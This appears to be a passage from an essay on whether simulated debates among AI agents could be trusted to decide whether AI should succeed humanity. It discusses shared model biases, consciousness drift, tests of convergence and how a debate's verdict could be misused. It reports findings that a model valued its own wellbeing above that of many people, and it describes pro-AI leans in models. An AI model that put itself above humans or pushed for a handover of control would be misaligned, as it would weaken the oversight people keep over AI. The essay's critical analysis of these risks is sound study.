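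The bias is consistent, but it need not mean that a model favours AI rule. The model may exaggerate AI salaries because its training text is full of enthusiasm about them. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) is closer to the subject because it surveys attitudes to artificial general intelligence. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, the seven models surveyed, including GPT-4 and Bard, were more positive than the people.

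*Utility Engineering* (2025) is more relevant still because it concerns whose welfare matters. It used models' choices between many pairs of outcomes to infer how they value each one. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of many people, including the average middle-class American, and valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tested ten models on dilemmas and found that they gave justice and privacy more weight when an action affected humans than when it affected AIs. The more capable models ranked their values more similarly in the two cases. A model that applies the same values to both might be more willing to see an AI as a rightful successor, though the study did not test this.

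Other answers lean the opposite way. Opper also shows Claude Opus 4.6 voting no on a question that described humanity as obsolete and included the phrase "glory to the AI revolution". The model described AI as a tool that lacks consciousness, moral agency and desires. The question's wording made a no almost inevitable, so the vote is weak evidence of the model's considered position. But developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model that has learned to call itself a tool will probably argue against succession. Agreement on "no" among such models would deserve as little trust as agreement on "yes" among models with a pro-AI lean.

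#### Consciousness as a premise

Many people think an AI successor would be worth having only if it could have experiences that matter. Long conversations between some models drift towards talk of a shared consciousness, and in a debate on succession that drift would give the side in favour a premise. The agents could then argue validly from a claim they had reached by encouraging each other. To detect this, an observer has to record when the claim first appears and which argument, if any, supported it.

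*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread themselves among agents, scores text on AI welfare on a scale from 0 to 3 that could help identify drift. Musings about uncertainty that reach no position score 0, general remarks about precaution score 1, an argument that AIs can be wronged scores 2, and a proposal for specific protections, such as a right not to be deleted arbitrarily, scores 3. A debate that moved from 0 to 3 without any new arguments would look like drift.

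Bentham's Bulldog considers the opposite worry, that an AI without consciousness may be unable to see why pleasure is good or pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human text will probably pick up human intuitions, and that developers could create conscious AIs for the task if necessary. Learning from human text would make the models' moral judgments more sensible but less independent of one another, since the models would all have learned from much the same writing.

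#### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

A wrong verdict about school uniforms costs little. Let *p* be the probability that succession is right, G the loss from wrongly refusing it, and L the loss from wrongly carrying it out. Going ahead makes sense only if

p·G > (1 − p)·L

If L is ten times G, *p* has to exceed 10/11, or 90.9%. In the first table, the debates that respond to the truth raise *p* to 90.5%, just below that threshold. L is probably more than ten times G if humanity can refuse now and reconsider later, because refusing would then mean only a delay, while a handover may leave nobody able to reverse it.

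People who have already made up their minds about succession could also use a debate's verdict to support their position. Commenters on Bentham's Bulldog's hand-off essay at Forethought objected that states and companies control their AIs so completely that they could shape how all of them vote. A sponsor who chooses a debate's models, instructions and stopping point could likewise shape its outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that worshipped AI, and warns that an ideology of giving up humanity's power to set its own goals could soon gain support. A movement with that ideology would find it useful to announce that a thousand AIs had debated the matter and agreed.

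### Human groups also agree for bad reasons

One fair objection is that human discussion also shifts opinions. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have documented group polarization, in which people who lean one way before a discussion tend to lean further that way after it. This may be because members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, or because they want the others' approval. The first explanation resembles the way a uniform panel of models amplifies its shared lean. Groups of people and groups of models also both became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. On succession, humans have a stake in the outcome and would probably lean against it.

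In Shao's data, 11 of the 100 human groups agreed on the right answer to the puzzle and 13 agreed on a wrong one. The reasoning agents did far better than the human groups on the classic version. When a model knows how to solve a problem, groups of its agents may be more trustworthy than groups of ordinary people.

The groups differed most in how often they failed to agree. In the 45 groups where every person took part, 51% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85% of the agent groups without reasoning and 96% of those with it. (Over all 100 groups, the human figure ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts the fifth of participants who never posted.) Leike wanted simulated deliberation compared with real deliberation in this way before anyone relied on the simulation, and here the simulation overstated agreement. Disagreement among people is a sign that a question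 is hard, and that sign was missing when agents agreed on the reworded puzzle.

People also bring different upbringings and interests to a discussion, much as owners' separate instructions kept the topics on Moltbook varied. Those differences don't guarantee a good outcome, but they make it less likely to depend on one quirk of training.

### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, relies on AIs' track records rather than on agreement among them. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions could differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or general principles, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend lessons from evidence to questions that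 evidence can't settle. The developers would test the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the ones that did best the questions whose answers nobody can check. They could also combine the views of several AIs with good records, so that the quirks of any one constitution matter less.

A method's record on checkable questions addresses the main weakness of the convergence argument. It estimates how often the method leads to false conclusions, which is the number needed to apply Bayes' rule. An attractor that pulls the method towards pleasant falsehoods should produce a poor record, provided it also operates on the checkable questions.

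The argument depends on that proviso. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about physics may differ from the best way to reason about ethics. Ethics may require the right starting intuitions, which no amount of forecasting practice would supply. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent AIs might lack the biases that distort human intuitions, such as a failure to grasp large numbers. That would remove one source of error but wouldn't show that the remaining intuitions were correct.

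Evidence from current models adds two difficulties. DeepSeek's reasoning mode did very well on the classic Wason task but poorly on a version with the same logic, so a good record may not carry over even to closely related questions. And because more accurate models share more of their errors, choosing AIs by their record may select a group that makes the same mistakes. The constitutions were supposed to make the AIs different, but it is unknown whether differences in stated rules would survive training to superintelligence. A developer could measure how correlated the AIs' errors are before treating their agreement as confirmation.

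### Arguments without a verdict

A simulated debate may be worth running even if nobody trusts its conclusion. A person can judge an argument without trusting whoever produced it, so agents that could not settle the question of AI succession might still raise a consideration people had missed. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote got right. A debate may similarly include good arguments that its conclusion does not reflect.

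*KITA AI* (2026) describes a public policy system built on this idea and designed around needs that people at the United Nations described to the UN's university. The system lists the people and groups a policy affects, has agents debate with their disagreements stated explicitly, and reports what each position might lead to under several value systems, after which people decide. For succession, the list would have to include people who want no successor, people who want to merge with machines, and perhaps the AIs.

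An attractor can also influence which arguments appear and how well the agents develop them, so leaving out the verdict doesn't remove all its effects. Designers therefore need to collect arguments at the right stage. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents draft constitutions, once from their proposals alone and once from the debate that followed. The debate shifted the emphasis but kept the proposals' content, and the final text was no more or less novel. Some sessions included a Hegemon, an agent whose role set it against the rest. Its objections appeared in the debate but not in the constitution, because one vote out of six could not defeat anything.

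If nineteen arguments in a transcript favour succession and one opposes it, the ratio reflects the models' habits at least as much as the merits of each position. To protect readers from one-sided persuasion, a designer can ask separate agents to make the best case for each position and give readers the same amount of each, though this may make a weak position look stronger than it is.

### Telling discovery from attraction

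Anyone who does want to rely on the verdict needs to know whether the agents found a good answer or would have ended up there anyway. Changing one feature of the debate at a time can rule out some explanations:

| Change | If agents yield to one another | If the models share a lean | If agents track the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the starting positions | Verdict follows the opening majority | Same verdict | Same verdict |
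| Hide the other agents' messages | Agreement falls | Agreement remains | Agreement may fall |
| Swap the models | Verdict may vary | Same verdict if all models have the lean | Same verdict |
| Run the debate for longer | Agreement persists | Agreement persists | Verdict changes only for a good reason |
| Use disputes that have since been settled | Errors follow the opening majority | Errors follow the lean | Few errors |

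If argument decides the outcome, debates that start with a nine-to-one majority for succession should reach the same verdict as debates that start with a nine-to-one majority against it. Matching verdicts would rule out simple conformity to the majority, but not an attractor, which would also draw both sets of debates to the same verdict. Reversing the wording of the statement detects a different problem, since some agents agree with both a statement and its opposite.

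The test also requires agents to hold the positions the designer gives them. In *Can AI agents make law?*, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions when it ran on Z.ai's model, and against none of them in four sessions with Mistral's. Because the Mistral agent did not hold its assigned position, reversing the assignment would not have reversed the agent's actual position.

Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the classic puzzle. Among agents without reasoning, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it had come from reading each other's messages. Among agents with reasoning, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents were reaching the same answer independently, and that answer was usually right. In a debate on succession, the same result could come from a leaning the models share, so agreement between agents that can't see each other's messages is not necessarily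 well founded.

Shao's main finding held for another model family. Groups built from Qwen3 14B reached full agreement 66% of the time, and nearly two thirds of those agreed on a wrong answer. Models from two developers can evidently share a fault, so replacing one leading model with another is a weak test. A better test would change the models' lean directly, as Brockers and colleagues did with messages about climate change. A designer could train one copy of a model on writing that favours succession and another on writing that opposes it. If both copies then converged on one verdict, their original lean would be a poor explanation for it. If each copy kept the view it was trained on, the debates would have measured the effect of that training.

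Stopping a debate at several points shows whether the verdict depends on the cut-off. Shao switched off the rules that ended discussions early, and the agents still agreed 87% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it. But they had typically reached a shared answer within two to five rounds, so a debate of a thousand rounds mostly tests whether agreement lasts. To test whether the agents still respond to arguments, a designer could introduce a strong new objection late in one run and a weak objection of the same length late in another. If they do, they should change their positions more after the strong objection.

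**Disputes since settled** provide the only test that compares the agents' verdicts with the truth. The designer collects questions that were open when the models' training data ended and have since been answered, such as mathematical conjectures, experimental results and forecasts. Famous old disputes are unsuitable because the training data already includes their outcomes. The designer then applies Bayes' rule to the rates at which debates converge on true and false claims. If debates wrongly converged on 10 of 100 false claims, the real rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%. With 95% convergence on true claims, agreement would then raise a 50% prior to between 84% and 95%.

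Those figures would apply to conjectures and forecasts, and the step from there to succession is as uncertain as in Shulman's plan. Moral disputes that people now consider settled, such as the one over slavery, would be a closer comparison, but models have learned the modern verdict from their training text. A developer could train a model only on writing from before abolition and see where its debates ended. But "settled" here means that most people came to agree, so the experiment would show whether simulated debaters can anticipate later opinion. Showing that later opinion was right would take a separate argument.
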